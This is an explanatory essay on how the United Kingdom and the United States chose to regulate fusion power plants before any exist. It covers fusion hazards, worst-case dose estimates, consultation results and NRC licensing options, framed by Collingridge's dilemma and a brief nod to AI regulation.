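# Regulating Fusion Before It Works, and Whether the Approach Suits AI Systems Not Yet Built

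## What fusion machines do, what makes them hazardous, and how nuclear licensing works

Nuclear fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones, and it powers the Sun. A fusion machine produces this reaction on Earth and captures its products, including energy. American law has used the term "fusion machine" instead of "fusion reactor" since 2024. No fusion machine supplies electricity yet, but in the early 2020s the United Kingdom and the United States decided how they would license fusion power plants. Both kept them out of the rules written for fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei that powers every nuclear power station now running. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian nuclear activity, made the decision. Lawmakers now face a similar choice over artificial intelligence, where developers expect to build systems much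 more capable than today's. Whether the fusion approach could work for AI depends a good deal on what regulators already knew about fusion when they chose, which was mostly physics.

### Fusion and fission

Most planned fusion machines would burn a mixture of two heavy forms of hydrogen: deuterium, which is stable and plentiful in seawater, and tritium, which is radioactive and scarce. When a nucleus of each fuse, they produce a helium nucleus and a free neutron. Together these weigh slightly less than the original nuclei, and the missing mass is released as energy. Tammy Ma, who directs a fusion institute at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, said at the Council on Foreign Relations' public meeting *Demystifying Nuclear Fusion* (2026) that fusion is three to six times as energetic as fission. The neutron carries away most of the energy. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress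 toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, give 14.1 million electronvolts for the neutron and 3.5 million for the helium nucleus (an electronvolt is a unit of energy used for single atoms).

Fusion is difficult because the nuclei are positively charged and repel each other. The fuel has to be very hot for them to meet, and it has to stay dense enough for long enough to release energy faster than it loses it. John Lawson, a British engineer, worked out these conditions in 1955. Below roughly 50 million degrees Celsius, a deuterium-tritium fuel radiates away more energy than the helium nuclei it produces put back, however well the machine confines it. At these temperatures the fuel is a plasma, a gas of loose nuclei and electrons, and it cools at once if it touches a wall. Engineers have two main ways to prevent this. At Livermore's National Ignition Facility (NIF), lasers heat the inside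 of a small metal can, and the resulting X-rays crush a fuel capsule for an instant. A tokamak, a doughnut-shaped vessel ringed with magnets, holds a much thinner plasma for much longer.

Fission reactors usually run on uranium enriched in the isotope uranium-235. When a neutron strikes a nucleus, the nucleus splits into lighter, mostly radioactive fragments and releases more neutrons, which split more nuclei in a chain reaction. A reactor core holds enough fuel for a year or more, and operators must keep each generation of neutrons the same size as the one before.

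Fusion has no equivalent of fission's chain reaction, because its neutrons leave the plasma without starting further fusions. The helium nuclei stay behind and warm the fuel, so a good plasma partly heats itself, but only while something holds it together, and a tokamak vessel contains just a few seconds' worth of fuel at any moment. *Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026), a proposed NRC rule, explains that operators of a fusion machine need active control to keep the reaction going, whereas operators of a fission reactor need it both to hold the reaction steady and to stop it.

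An earlier staff paper, the NRC's *Licensing and Regulating Fusion Energy Systems* (2022), follows one accident through. Suppose the vessel cracks. The plasma can exist only in a vacuum, so the reaction ends when air gets in, and since air should enter faster than tritium can diffuse out, the first release ought to be small. (This was a draft for discussion, and the staff marked it as no official position of the agency.)

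The heat that remains after shutdown matters more for safety than the reaction itself. At Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the chain reaction had already stopped when the cores melted. Fission fragments keep decaying and giving off heat whatever the operators do. This heat is 6 or 7 percent of full power at shutdown, or some 200 megawatts in a large reactor, and still around half a percent a day later. A fission plant therefore needs emergency cooling that works when everything else has failed. A fusion machine also has decay heat, because neutrons make its metal structure radioactive, but the NRC does not expect it to require engineered emergency cooling. In 2022 its staff cited European studies of unbuilt power plants in which even a total loss of active cooling would not melt the structure. The physics in those studies is well understood, but nobody has run a fusion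 machine at that scale for long enough to check the result.

### The hazards of a fusion machine

Tritium is the most mobile radioactive material in a fusion plant. Its radiation is too weak to get through skin, so it harms people who breathe it, swallow it or absorb it as water. Because it is chemically hydrogen, it turns readily into water and seeps into metals. Half of any quantity decays in about twelve years. A plant that produced a gigawatt of fusion heat for a year would burn roughly 56 kilograms, far more than the world's suppliers make, so most designers plan to surround the plasma with lithium, in which the escaping neutrons breed new tritium. The stock on site at any one time would be much smaller. ITER, the international experimental tokamak under construction in southern France, expects to hold at most 4 kilograms, or about 40 million curies (one curie is 37 billion radioactive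 decays a second). Companies planning machines in the United States have told the NRC to expect 5 to 10 million curies, or roughly half a kilogram to a kilogram. This would be spread among storage, the processing plant, the vessel and the metal of the structure.

Neutrons are dangerous only while the machine runs. Neutrons from deuterium-tritium fusion carry about seven times the energy of a typical fission neutron and pass easily through matter, so the machine needs thick shielding against them and the gamma rays they produce.

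Neutrons from fusion also make the machine's own structure radioactive, a process called activation. The amount of activated material grows for as long as the plant operates. Maintenance workers are the first to deal with it, and whoever dismantles the plant has to deal with the rest. In 2022 the NRC's staff expected most of the waste to be low-level and none of it to be the long-lived, highly radioactive kind that has to cool before disposal. How far that holds for a given plant depends partly on the alloys its designers choose.

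Plasma striking the inner wall also wears it away into fine dust that contains both tritium and activation products. This dust could spread more easily in an accident than solid steel, so a small mass of it could pose a greater risk to people nearby than many tonnes of activated steel.

The magnets are also hazardous because of the energy they store. Large tokamaks use superconducting coils, and ITER's hold about 51 gigajoules in their magnetic fields, roughly the energy of twelve tonnes of TNT. If a coil suddenly stops superconducting, its electrical resistance turns the stored energy into heat, so designers add circuits to drain the energy safely. The NRC reasonably leaves magnets off its list of radiological hazards because they emit no radiation, but a violent magnet failure could damage the barriers that keep tritium and dust inside.

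These hazards vary greatly with the fuel. Fusing a proton with boron-11 produces three helium nuclei and no neutron. Fusing deuterium with helium-3 produces a helium nucleus and a proton, again with no neutron, but the deuterium nuclei in the mixture also fuse with one another. About half of those reactions make tritium, and the other half release a neutron. Rules for "fusion" as a whole therefore cover machines that contain quite different amounts of radioactive material.

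### Q, and what it means for fusion to work

Physicists track progress with a ratio called Q, the fusion energy a machine produces divided by the energy that went into heating the fuel. A machine reaches scientific break-even at Q = 1, when the two are equal. Q does not count the electricity that the heating equipment wastes or the energy lost in turning heat back into electricity. Wurzel and Hsu therefore keep it separate from engineering gain, which is the power a plant sends to the grid divided by the power it has to feed back into itself.

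Some rough arithmetic illustrates the distance between the two. Suppose that a tokamak's heating equipment delivers half of the electricity it draws to the plasma, and that the plant turns 40 percent of its heat into electricity. For every unit of heat put into the plasma, Q + 1 units come out, and the plant makes 0.4 × (Q + 1) units of electricity. Two of those units go back to the heating equipment. At Q = 4 nothing is left over. At Q = 20 the plant makes 8.4 units, keeps 2 and sells 6.4. Lasers waste more electricity. If they were 10 percent efficient, the plant would have to feed back 10 units instead of 2, and it would need a Q of about 100 to sell about three times as much as it kept, as the tokamak does at Q = 20. The efficiencies are round numbers and the calculation ignores pumps and refrigeration, but the results agree with the thresholds that Wurzel and Hsu consider likely for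 practical power, which are a Q of at least 20 for magnetic machines and at least 100 for laser ones.

The claim that fusion "works" could mean that a machine has passed scientific break-even, that a plant makes more electricity than it uses, or that a company can sell power reliably at a price customers will pay. By late 2026 only the first had happened, and only at NIF.

Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, date the event to 5 December 2022, when a shot at NIF reached a Q of 1.5. The record shot came on 7 April 2025, when the lasers delivered 2.08 megajoules to the target and the fuel released 8.6, a gain of 4.13, according to the laboratory's annual report (LLNL, 2026). That was still the record yield in March 2026, according to the laboratory's report on a meeting of the facility's users (LLNL, 2026). NIF, which was not built as a power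 plant, draws about 300 megajoules from the grid to fire its lasers once, so even the record shot released heat equal to only about 3 percent of the electricity used.

Magnetic machines have not yet reached break-even. The Joint European Torus, a tokamak in Oxfordshire that closed at the end of 2023, reached a Q of 0.33 in its 2021 campaign and 0.37 in 2023, though its operators were aiming for long pulses and a record energy total rather than gain. The next serious attempt is SPARC, a tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building in Massachusetts. Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, a post on the company's blog dated 28 August, expected SPARC to start operating "in coming months". Its engineers designed it for a Q above 10, but they plan to begin with low-power plasmas and work up, so it will not pass break-even as soon as it switches on.

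No fusion experiment had produced more electricity than its facility consumed, according to Nuclear-news' *Nuclear fusion’s moment of truth* (2026), a press article that a campaign site reposted in September. Commonwealth Fusion Systems has published a set of papers that, the company says, confirm that its planned ARC power plant will do so. Gibney (2026) reported in *Nuclear-fusion firm says plant will deliver electricity to grid* that other researchers want to see results from an operating machine first. Commercial power is further off, and the dates for it come from companies that are raising money. About 70 percent of fusion firms still expect it by the 2030s, according to Banks (2026) in *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn*. Helion, a Washington state company valued at $15.5 billion, has started to hedge on when it will sell electricity, according to Neuhauser (2026)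 in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*.

### Hazard, risk and dose

A hazard is something that can do harm, while risk also includes how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. A kilogram of tritium is the same hazard in a sealed steel container as in a leaking pipe, but the leaking pipe poses a much greater risk to people nearby. Much of the argument over fusion rules is about whether regulators should focus on the tritium inventory, which is large, or on the chance that much of it escapes, which developers say is small.

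Regulators compare radiation risks by estimating dose, a measure of likely harm to the body that accounts for the type of radiation and the organs it reaches. The United States measures dose in rem, and most other countries use sieverts or millisieverts (mSv). One rem is 10 mSv.

A chest X-ray gives 0.1 mSv or less, and a chest CT scan about 6 or 7. The average American receives around 6 mSv a year, about half of it from medicine, while the British average is closer to 3. Under American rules, a licensed operation may add no more than 1 mSv a year to the dose of any member of the public, and a radiation worker may receive no more than 50 mSv a year. Radiation sickness begins at several hundred millisieverts received in a short time. Below that, the concern is a small added chance of cancer years later.

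In the United States, an applicant for a fusion license must prepare an emergency plan to protect the public if its worst accident could expose someone off site to more than 1 rem (10 mSv) of radiation. That is the dose from one or two chest CT scans. The NRC expects credible accidents at the machines now under development to stay below this threshold, though the size of the hazard is in dispute.

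### What a license does

In most businesses a company may do whatever the law does not forbid, and it answers for any harm afterwards. Under licensing, the law forbids the activity until a regulator permits it, and the applicant has to supply the evidence. The NRC may grant a materials license only if it finds that the application meets the Atomic Energy Act, including its requirement to protect public health and safety. It can require more information before it decides, and it can attach conditions or issue orders later. A license also establishes who is responsible, so inspectors know whom to contact and, if the plant closes, the regulator knows who should have set money aside to clean it up.

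This is worth the trouble where an accident could hurt people who never agreed to the risk and whom money afterwards would not make whole. The cost falls on everyone who applies, safe or not, and it falls early, before the applicant has earned anything. For a young company the weight of the license can decide whether it builds at all. This is why regulators speak of proportionate regulation, which means matching the weight of the rules to the size of the hazard. (American documents use "risk-informed" for a similar idea.)

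American law offered two routes for licensing fusion. The more demanding was to license a fusion machine as a "utilization facility". The Atomic Energy Act's definition of that term includes equipment "peculiarly adapted for making use of atomic energy" in a way that could affect public health, and the NRC's staff concluded in 2022 that a fusion machine could qualify. The NRC's own regulations define the category more narrowly, based on nuclear reactors, which must sustain a fission chain reaction. Congress wrote the requirements for these licenses with fission plants in mind, and the staff named several that would need rethinking for fusion: hearings even when no one objects, restrictions on foreign ownership, and a special accident insurance scheme.

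The lighter route is for byproduct material, a category that includes substances made radioactive in reactors and particle accelerators. Its rules, in Part 30 of the nuclear regulations, already cover everything from portable gauges to large industrial irradiators. The license covers possessing, producing and using radioactive material. An applicant has to state which radioactive substances it will hold and in what amounts, and show that it can keep doses within the limits. Larger quantities bring further duties, such as planning for emergencies and setting aside money for decommissioning. State governments often issue the license, because many states have taken over this part of the NRC's work by agreement. The NRC's *Fusion Machine* page describes these Agreement States as its regulatory partners. In 2023 the five commissioners chose this route for fusion.

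The British equivalent of the heavy route is the nuclear site licence. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, nobody may build or run a fission power station without one from the Office for Nuclear Regulation. The licence has 36 standard conditions that apply from construction through operation to decommissioning, and the regulator can halt work at many points. Fusion plants do not need a site licence, and the general safety and environmental regulators supervise them instead.

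### Collingridge's dilemma

Settling the rules for fusion before a plant exists raises a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are plain, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission in the early 1900s that worried most about the dust cars threw up from untarred roads. Almost anything about cars could still have been changed then, but the commission had no way of foreseeing what they would do to cities.

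Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this. He advised decision-makers to assume they would make mistakes, and to prefer choices whose errors they could discover quickly and correct easily. This counts against waiting as much as against detailed early rules, because an industry that develops without rules can also become hard to change.

In 2009 the NRC's commissioners asserted their authority over commercial fusion devices that could affect public health or national security, but told their staff to hold off on serious work until deployment became more predictable. That was a sensible use of staff time when no company was close to building one. By 2022 firms were raising billions, choosing sites and asking for regulatory certainty. If the NRC had waited until the first plants were built, its rule would have come too late to shape their design.

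Fusion is an easier case of the dilemma than the car was. A regulator who knows the fuel, the tritium inventory and the energy stored in the machine can calculate an upper bound on the worst release before anyone builds the plant, because the same physics applies to the design and the finished machine. The regulator cannot know that early how real plants will age, how much tritium their metal will absorb, how often components will fail, or whether a company will propose an unforeseen design.

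## The United Kingdom keeps fusion outside nuclear site licensing

British officials attempted a calculation of this kind before they decided who should regulate fusion power plants. They estimated how much radiation a neighbor could receive if every barrier in a plant failed, and judged that the bodies already regulating fusion experiments could handle a hazard of that size. Those bodies are the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces workplace safety law in Great Britain, and, in England, the Environment Agency, which controls pollution and radioactive waste. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) keeps only a minor role.

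### From experiments to power plants, 2019 to 2026

Officials began working on fusion rules with regulators and outside experts in about 2019. HSE and the environmental regulators had already supervised the fusion experiments at Culham in Oxfordshire for more than thirty years. In 2021 the Regulatory Horizons Council, an independent committee that advises ministers on rules for new technologies, recommended that the same regulators stay in charge of fusion. It also asked for clearer guidance, a public consultation and a plan for any extra training the regulators' staff might need.

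Ministers consulted on their proposals that October in a Green Paper, the UK Government's *Towards Fusion Energy* (2021). They wanted rules that protected people and the environment in proportion to the hazard, but also to make Britain "the best place in the world for commercialising fusion energy". In June 2022 they confirmed the plan in a formal response, the UK Government's *Towards Fusion Energy* (2022), and Parliament put the exclusion from site licensing into the Energy Act 2023. The government has been preparing a planning policy for fusion plants, EN-8, since 2024. In March 2026 a new fusion strategy, the UK Government's *A new energy revolution* (2026), came with more than £2.5 billion of public money over five years and a promise to settle the remaining regulatory questions by the end of the Parliament.

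### Estimating the worst accident

Officials relied on evidence from the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), the public body that ran the Joint European Torus. Its safety specialists reviewed published studies of conceptual tokamak power plants in a technology report, *Safety and Waste Aspects for Fusion Power Plants* (2021). The UKAEA also works to make fusion succeed, and it started the government's project to build a prototype power plant, the Spherical Tokamak for Energy Production (STEP). The specialists belong to a separate unit, the Fusion Safety Authority, but even the Green Paper describes that unit's scrutiny as only "quasi-independent".

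A fusion plant keeps its radioactive material behind several barriers. In a tokamak, the innermost is the steel vacuum vessel, which sits inside a cryostat, the chamber that keeps the magnets cold. Both are inside a building with concrete two to three meters thick, filters, and equipment that strips tritium from the air. The specialists considered what would escape if the vessel failed, if the building then leaked as well, and if no barrier held, without trying to predict everything that might cause these failures.

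| What fails | Worst dose 1 km away | Worst dose 10 km away | Likelihood over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vessel and cryostat; the building and its filters still work | A few microsieverts | Under 1 microsievert | 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 20,000 |
| The vessel, cryostat and ventilation, so that the building leaks | A few millisieverts | Under 1 millisievert | Under 1 in 200,000 |
| Everything, after an extreme earthquake or malicious damage | Under 1 sievert | 10 to 100 millisieverts | Under 1 in 2,000,000 |

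A microsievert is a thousandth of a millisievert, and a passenger on a transatlantic flight receives a few of them. Officials at first called the effects of a total failure mild to moderate. After the UK Health Security Agency queried the wording, they accepted that some people could suffer nausea and lose white blood cells.

Several assumptions push these figures upward. The analyses assume that the person exposed stays outdoors for seven days at the nearest point, a kilometer from the plant, and that the whole release takes place within an hour. Most also assume that all the escaping tritium has turned into tritiated water, which is about 10,000 times as toxic as tritium gas, although most of the tritium in a plant would be gas.

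In 2022 officials added a technical annex, written with the UKAEA unit and the Nuclear Innovation and Research Office, to answer critics who thought the scenarios left hazards out. The annex describes how the energy stored in a plant could start an accident. A failing magnet might start an electric arc and throw molten metal against the vessel. Water leaking onto hot components could flash into steam, hydrogen or dust could explode, and liquid helium could boil suddenly and burst a barrier. None of these events could release more than the scenario in which every barrier has already failed. The UK Government therefore had "high confidence" that later, more detailed studies would stay within its estimates.

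That reasoning is sound with respect to causes, and it means a regulator does not have to foresee them all. But it still depends on how much radioactive material the plant holds, and the Green Paper's figures for this are inconsistent. Officials expected a few kilograms of tritium and equated this with 4 × 10¹⁸ becquerels (one becquerel is one radioactive decay per second), which is about 11 kilograms. Elsewhere they used about 10¹⁸ becquerels, or roughly 3 kilograms, and in one example a single kilogram. None of these amounts is lower than companies in the United States now expect, so the inconsistency probably does not undermine the conclusion. EUROfusion, the European research consortium, pointed out that the real figures would depend on designs that were not yet fixed.

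Smaller machines should need less tritium, but they concentrate their decay heat in less space. According to the annex, assessments would need revisiting as such plants operated. The studies mostly covered tokamaks, and for laser fusion and similar approaches the annex relies on information it acknowledges is limited.

The likelihoods are weaker evidence than the doses. They correspond to bands in the British regulations on radiation emergencies and are not based on an operating record. The estimated chance of the total failure is less than one in ten million per year. Officials added that an earthquake strong enough to destroy the building would do far more harm than the radiation released. This is a fair point about earthquakes, but the scenario also covers malicious damage, and an attack on a plant need not devastate the area around it.

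### The comparison with a chemical plant

The government concluded from these doses that the overall hazard of a fusion plant would be comparable with that of other sites HSE and the environmental regulators already supervise, "such as a large chemical plant". HSE oversees oil refineries, offshore platforms, gas pipelines and explosives factories, some of which could kill many people in a bad accident. On this reasoning, the size of the hazard is no reason to move fusion to ONR.

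The Green Paper and the response contain no estimate of deaths or injuries from a chemical accident to set against the radiation doses, so the comparison is a judgment about rough magnitude. The comparison also leaves out the kind of harm. Ministers accepted that the radiation hazard was "different in its composition" from those in HSE's other industries, so the regulators would have to learn about tritium and activated dust regardless of the hazard's overall size.

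### What 58 respondents thought

Of the 58 responses, nine came from energy, engineering and technology companies, nine from private individuals, eight from academics, six from research organizations and six from fusion companies. The rest came from regulators, non-governmental organizations, local authorities, industry bodies and three senders whom officials could not classify. Among those who answered the questions about themselves, 84 percent already knew a lot about fusion and 94 percent wanted Britain to develop it.

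| Question | Answers | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you agree with the government's view of the hazards? | 49 | 63% | 27% | 10% |
| Should the existing regulatory approach continue? | 51 | 61% | 29% | 10% |
| Are the radiation and environmental permitting rules proportionate? | 48 | 56% | 19% | 25% |
| Should fusion plants count as nuclear installations under ONR? | 48 | 19% | 63% | 19% |
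| Should legislation confirm that they need no site licence? | 47 | 57% | 28% | 15% |
| Does fusion need a regime for liability to third parties? | 47 | 60% | 11% | 30% |
| Should developers and regulators engage formally during design? | 46 | 83% | 11% | 7% |
| Do you agree with the plan for keeping the rules under review? | 44 | 84% | 9% | 7% |

Support for the central proposal, to keep the existing approach, was uneven. Five of the eight academics who answered opposed it, as did five of the nine private individuals. Everyone else favored it by 24 to 5. Officials published these breakdowns but treated the overall majority as confirmation of the proposal.

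Some critics argued that a few hypothetical accidents could not represent such a complicated machine, and that it was too early to settle on an overall level of hazard. The Committee on Radioactive Waste Management, which advises the government, thought the worst-case method was reasonable but wanted more realistic accidents studied too, because this would do more for public confidence. The UK Government replied that the complexity made it essential for regulators to learn more, but did not change the size of the worst release. It left the more detailed studies to the companies and asked them to publish the results.

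Others doubted that HSE and the Environment Agency had the expertise to regulate fusion. They preferred ONR, which understands complex nuclear machinery and already licenses sites less dangerous than power stations, such as nuclear laboratories. Ministers conceded that site licensing was flexible and that ONR had deep experience. But they said the Nuclear Installations Act was meant mainly for higher-risk sites, such as those with fissionable material, and that the existing rules suited fusion better.

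This is the weakest part of the government's case. A site licence that can be adapted to a laboratory could presumably be adapted to a fusion plant, so the objection to licensing must rest on cost, delay and the message to investors as well as on hazard. Those concerns are real, and the 2026 strategy cites a 2025 review that found Britain the most expensive country in the world for building fission plants and attributed much of the expense to slow and disproportionate regulation.

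In another annex to the response, HSE described its long record with major hazards but said that "early work will be needed" to establish whether the current framework was proportionate for an operating fusion plant. It was more guarded than the ministers, who had answered that question in the same document.

The Environment Agency had already assessed a fusion machine, which was entered in a government competition for advanced reactor designs. It worked with specialists from the UKAEA and the Atomic Weapons Establishment because ONR does not regulate fusion. It also consulted on raising its fusion charges to pay for specialist staff. Officials suggested that the UKAEA's safety unit might become a standing source of technical advice to both regulators. Many respondents objected that the regulators' advisers had to be independent of an organization whose mission is to commercialize fusion.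 Ministers agreed with the principle but left the details for later.

### Closing two gaps in the 1965 Act

Fusion experiments did not need a site licence in 2022, but the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 could have required one for a power plant in two ways. The first concerned its initial fuel. The earliest plants will probably start up on tritium made in fission reactors, and a site that stores a large quantity of this tritium needs a licence. Tritium bred by fusion does not count towards that quantity, so a plant could have needed a licence when it opened but not once it made its own fuel.

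The other was about ministers' power to designate as a nuclear installation anything designed to produce or use "atomic energy". A 1946 act defines this as energy released from atomic nuclei by any process, which plainly includes fusion. The government did not intend to use the power but thought its existence left developers uncertain.

The Energy Act 2023 confirmed that fusion energy facilities are not subject to the 1965 Act, as the law firm CMS notes in *The future for fusion*. The UK Government's *Energy Security Bill factsheet* explains that site licensing exists for sites with materials such as uranium and plutonium and would be disproportionate for fusion. ONR supported legislating. The change also makes the decision harder to reverse, since a minister could previously have designated fusion plants, but a future government that wanted them under ONR would presumably have to go back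 to Parliament.

### What STEP has to do

UK Fusion Energy, a publicly funded company, plans to build STEP under this system on the site of a former coal power station at West Burton in Nottinghamshire. According to UKAEA's *Britain to lead the global race for fusion energy* (2026), construction should start from 2030. STEP Fusion's *New UK Fusion Energy strategy maps path to commercial fusion* gives 2040 as the date of first operations, with at least 100 megawatts of net power to follow as soon as practicable.

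Before anyone in Britain may use radiation for a new purpose, the government must find that the benefits outweigh the harm to health, a step called regulatory justification. Existing approvals cover fusion research but not energy production, so STEP's developer applied on 15 December 2025 on behalf of the whole fusion industry. The Secretary of State for the Environment decides on the application.

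The developer also needs planning permission. In England, a power station of more than 50 megawatts needs a development consent order, which a government minister grants or refuses. The national policy statement EN-8 will set the tests for that decision, and STEP expects to apply for an order in 2029. Ministers consulted on the outline of EN-8 in 2024. The UK Government's *Consultation on a new National Policy Statement for Fusion Energy* (2025) records their decision that it should cover every fusion technology and let developers propose their own sites. Ministers published the full text for comment in June 2026 as the UK Government's *Draft National Policy Statement for fusion energy generation (EN-8)* (2026).

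Under the draft, a minister may not refuse a plant because many people live nearby. The government justifies this by the low hazard of fusion, but its accident analysis estimated the dose to one person at a given distance. At a crowded site, more people would receive that same dose. Applicants must still show that they can meet the rules on radiation emergencies, which may be harder in a city.

The consultation on the draft drew 35 responses. *Responses to the public consultation on the draft National Policy Statement* (Shanks, 2026) reports that only one was substantially negative; its author thought the draft ignored unresolved problems of science, safety and fuel supply. None of the respondents identified themselves as academics or researchers. Shanks, the energy minister, expected parliamentary scrutiny to end on 30 November 2026 and intends to bring EN-8 into force in spring 2027.

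STEP will need a permit from the Environment Agency under the Environmental Permitting Regulations 2016 to keep and use radioactive material, make routine discharges, and store and dispose of waste. The operator has to use the best available techniques to limit its releases. Officials cited a 1995 European study that put the dose from a typical plant's routine discharges at less than a microsievert a year.

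HSE enforces the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and, under it, the Ionising Radiations Regulations 2017. An operator needs HSE's consent before working with radiation on this scale. Under a procedure that HSE was introducing in 2022, the operator submits a safety assessment, a radiation specialist reviews it, and HSE then inspects the plant. The law sets dose limits but does not prescribe how to meet them. Operators must show that they have reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, so the standard can rise as methods improve, without a rule change. Separate regulations cover lasers, strong magnetic fields and toxic substances such as beryllium.

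The 2019 emergency planning regulations apply to any site holding more than about two grams of tritium, and a power plant will hold many times that amount. Officials judged that an accident confined to the vessel would need no advance planning off site. If the building leaked, an outline plan might be needed, perhaps including advice to stay indoors for a few days. ONR still regulates the transport of radioactive material and checks that nuclear materials are not diverted to weapons.

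These permissions can run in parallel, and the minister who decides on planning should normally neither wait for the safety regulators nor second-guess them. The law does not require an environmental permit during construction, and in 2021 the government rejected compulsory "hold points" like those at which ONR can halt work on a fission plant. A fusion developer could therefore build most of a plant before HSE or the Environment Agency had formally approved it. The developer would bear the financial risk, but the Environment Agency argued in the consultation for early involvement because changes are easier to make on drawings than in a half-built plant. Early talks remain voluntary, although the government promised in its 2026 strategy to publish a process for them and a guide to the whole regulatory route by that summer.

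The rules on liability, security and decommissioning funding for fusion are still unsettled. In 2022 ministers accepted that fusion needed some form of liability regime, so that a plant's operator could pay for harm to its neighbors. By March 2026 they favored using the ordinary energy insurance market and warned that copying the arrangements for fission would stifle fusion. A security framework is still in development, and ministers hope that by autumn 2027 they will have a way to make operators fund decommissioning.

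### The ten-year review

Under the Green Paper, the government would review the whole framework at least every ten years because so much about fusion plants was uncertain. The reviews would continue until the technology matured, which the government did not expect before the 2050s. It would also reconsider the framework at any time if compelling evidence showed that prototypes were far more hazardous than comparable industrial sites. Officials said the regular reviews would consider a switch to site licensing if designs turned out more dangerous than expected.

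Of the 44 respondents who answered, 84 percent agreed with the plan for keeping the rules under review, but they differed over the interval. Some thought ten years was too long for a fast-moving technology and proposed five. Others, especially fusion developers, objected that a scheduled review would create uncertainty, because a company might design a plant under one set of rules and have to operate under another. One respondent suggested guaranteeing that any change would not affect plants already approved. The government instead dropped the fixed review and confirmed that the current regulators would keep responsibility for every prototype now planned in Britain, including those due in the 2030s and 2040s.

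The UK Government's remaining commitment, made in footnotes to its response, is to reconsider its approach if "compelling evidence" shows a hazard "far beyond" the 2021 estimate. Ministers did not specify a dose or a quantity of tritium that would meet the test, or say who would judge the evidence. Most of the evidence will come from developers, who have the least reason to present it as compelling. A scheduled review would have obliged officials to look for problems that nobody had reported to them.

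The response also describes the deployment of prototypes as a suitable occasion for "a more fundamental review", though ministers do not expect that review to change much and encouraged companies to plan accordingly. Real plants will supply far better evidence than paper studies, so waiting for them makes some sense, but it means a long delay. A ten-year review would have been due by about 2032, early in STEP's construction, whereas STEP will not operate until 2040. Private plants may operate sooner, but by then Collingridge's warning about late changes will apply to them.

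Developers' worry about uncertainty was legitimate. HSE and the Environment Agency can still tighten what they expect of a particular plant at any time, but the fixed review would have tested whether they were the right regulators. By contrast, ministers must normally review and update planning policy statements such as EN-8 at least every five years.

Fission-fusion hybrids are the one clear exception. These designs would use neutrons from fusion to split heavy atoms such as uranium, so they would contain fission products and far more radioactive material than the plants in the UKAEA's report. The government expects them to need a different approach and assumed in 2021 that they would fall under the existing nuclear regulations. The draft EN-8 excludes them and refers them to the planning policy for fission. A regulator can tell from a design whether a plant is a hybrid, before anyone builds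 it or takes measurements.

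## The United States chooses byproduct-material rules over reactor rules

The argument in Britain was over which agency should regulate fusion, while American officials argued over which of the NRC's rules should apply. Their choice also determined how much of the work would go to the states. They took fourteen years to decide and spent most of that time waiting.

### From waiting to a deadline

The wait began in July 2009, when the NRC's commissioners accepted a recommendation from their staff. In a memorandum, *Staff Requirements* (2009), they claimed authority over commercial fusion and told the staff to hold off on rules until deployment was more predictable, "by way of successful testing of a fusion technology". Until then the staff would study the legal and technical questions and cover fusion in their quarterly updates on new reactors.

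Congress ended the wait before anyone had run such a test. The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019 required the NRC to complete licensing rules for advanced reactors, which it defined to include fusion, by 31 December 2027. In October 2020, while considering the plan for those rules, known as Part 53, the commissioners asked the staff for options on fusion. The staff worked on fusion alongside Part 53, which they were writing mainly for new kinds of fission reactor.

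The nearest thing to a successful test, NIF's break-even shot, came only four weeks before the staff delivered their options.

Private companies did more to make the decision urgent. In September 2022 the NRC's staff wrote that several firms expected to prove their designs in the middle or late 2020s, and that many aimed to sell power in the 2030s. The staff prepared options without waiting to see which of these dates would prove right. They held six public meetings between January 2021 and June 2022, and officials from Agreement States joined the group that drafted the options. According to the NRC's transcript, the outside witnesses who spoke to the commissioners in November 2022 included Helion's general counsel, the chief executive of Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a radiation regulator from Wisconsin and the British official in charge of domestic fusion policy, whose government had confirmed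 its own decision five months earlier.

### Three ways to license the same machine

NRC staff sent the commissioners *Options for Licensing and Regulating Fusion Energy Systems* on 3 January 2023. In September 2022 they had published a draft with the arguments for and against each option.

The commissioners could have treated fusion machines as utilization facilities, the category for fission power reactors. They would have had to extend the definition, which covers only fission. The staff would then have had to identify the provisions of Part 53 that did not suit fusion and finish a second rulemaking before the 2027 deadline. Part 53 was supposed to fit any technology and match its requirements to the risk, which favored this option. But the staff thought the hazards of current designs looked more like those of byproduct material, and most commenters opposed the option. The staff would also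 have had to work out how the duties that Congress attached to these licenses should apply to fusion. And because the Atomic Energy Act lets only the NRC license utilization facilities, the states that already supervised fusion laboratories would have lost authority over the larger machines.

The staff offered two versions of the byproduct-material option. The first would add guidance but leave the regulations unchanged, since Agreement States had already licensed fusion experiments without new rules. But some future designs might not fit the existing definitions, and states might then treat the same machine differently. Larger plants might also need individual license conditions on emergencies, security, tritium losses and waste. The second version added a short rulemaking to define fusion devices and list what an application had to contain, so that requirements for emergency planning, security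 and design could increase with the hazard.

Their best precedent was the panoramic irradiator, a shielded room in which gamma rays sterilize goods such as medical supplies. A typical one contains 1 to 5 million curies of cobalt-60. Regulators licensed these machines case by case from the 1960s, using general requirements for adequate equipment, trained staff and dose limits. The NRC did not adopt dedicated rules until 1993, when the technology had stabilized. Some people the staff consulted expected fusion regulation to follow the same course.

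The irradiators hold a similar number of curies to what developers now expect at a fusion plant. Their cobalt would quickly kill anyone who stood next to it unshielded, but it is solid metal in sealed capsules, so it stays where it is. Tritium is much less dangerous to stand near but much harder to contain, because it can leak through steel. The irradiators are therefore good evidence that case-by-case licensing can handle a large hazard, but weaker evidence that it can handle one that is hard to contain.

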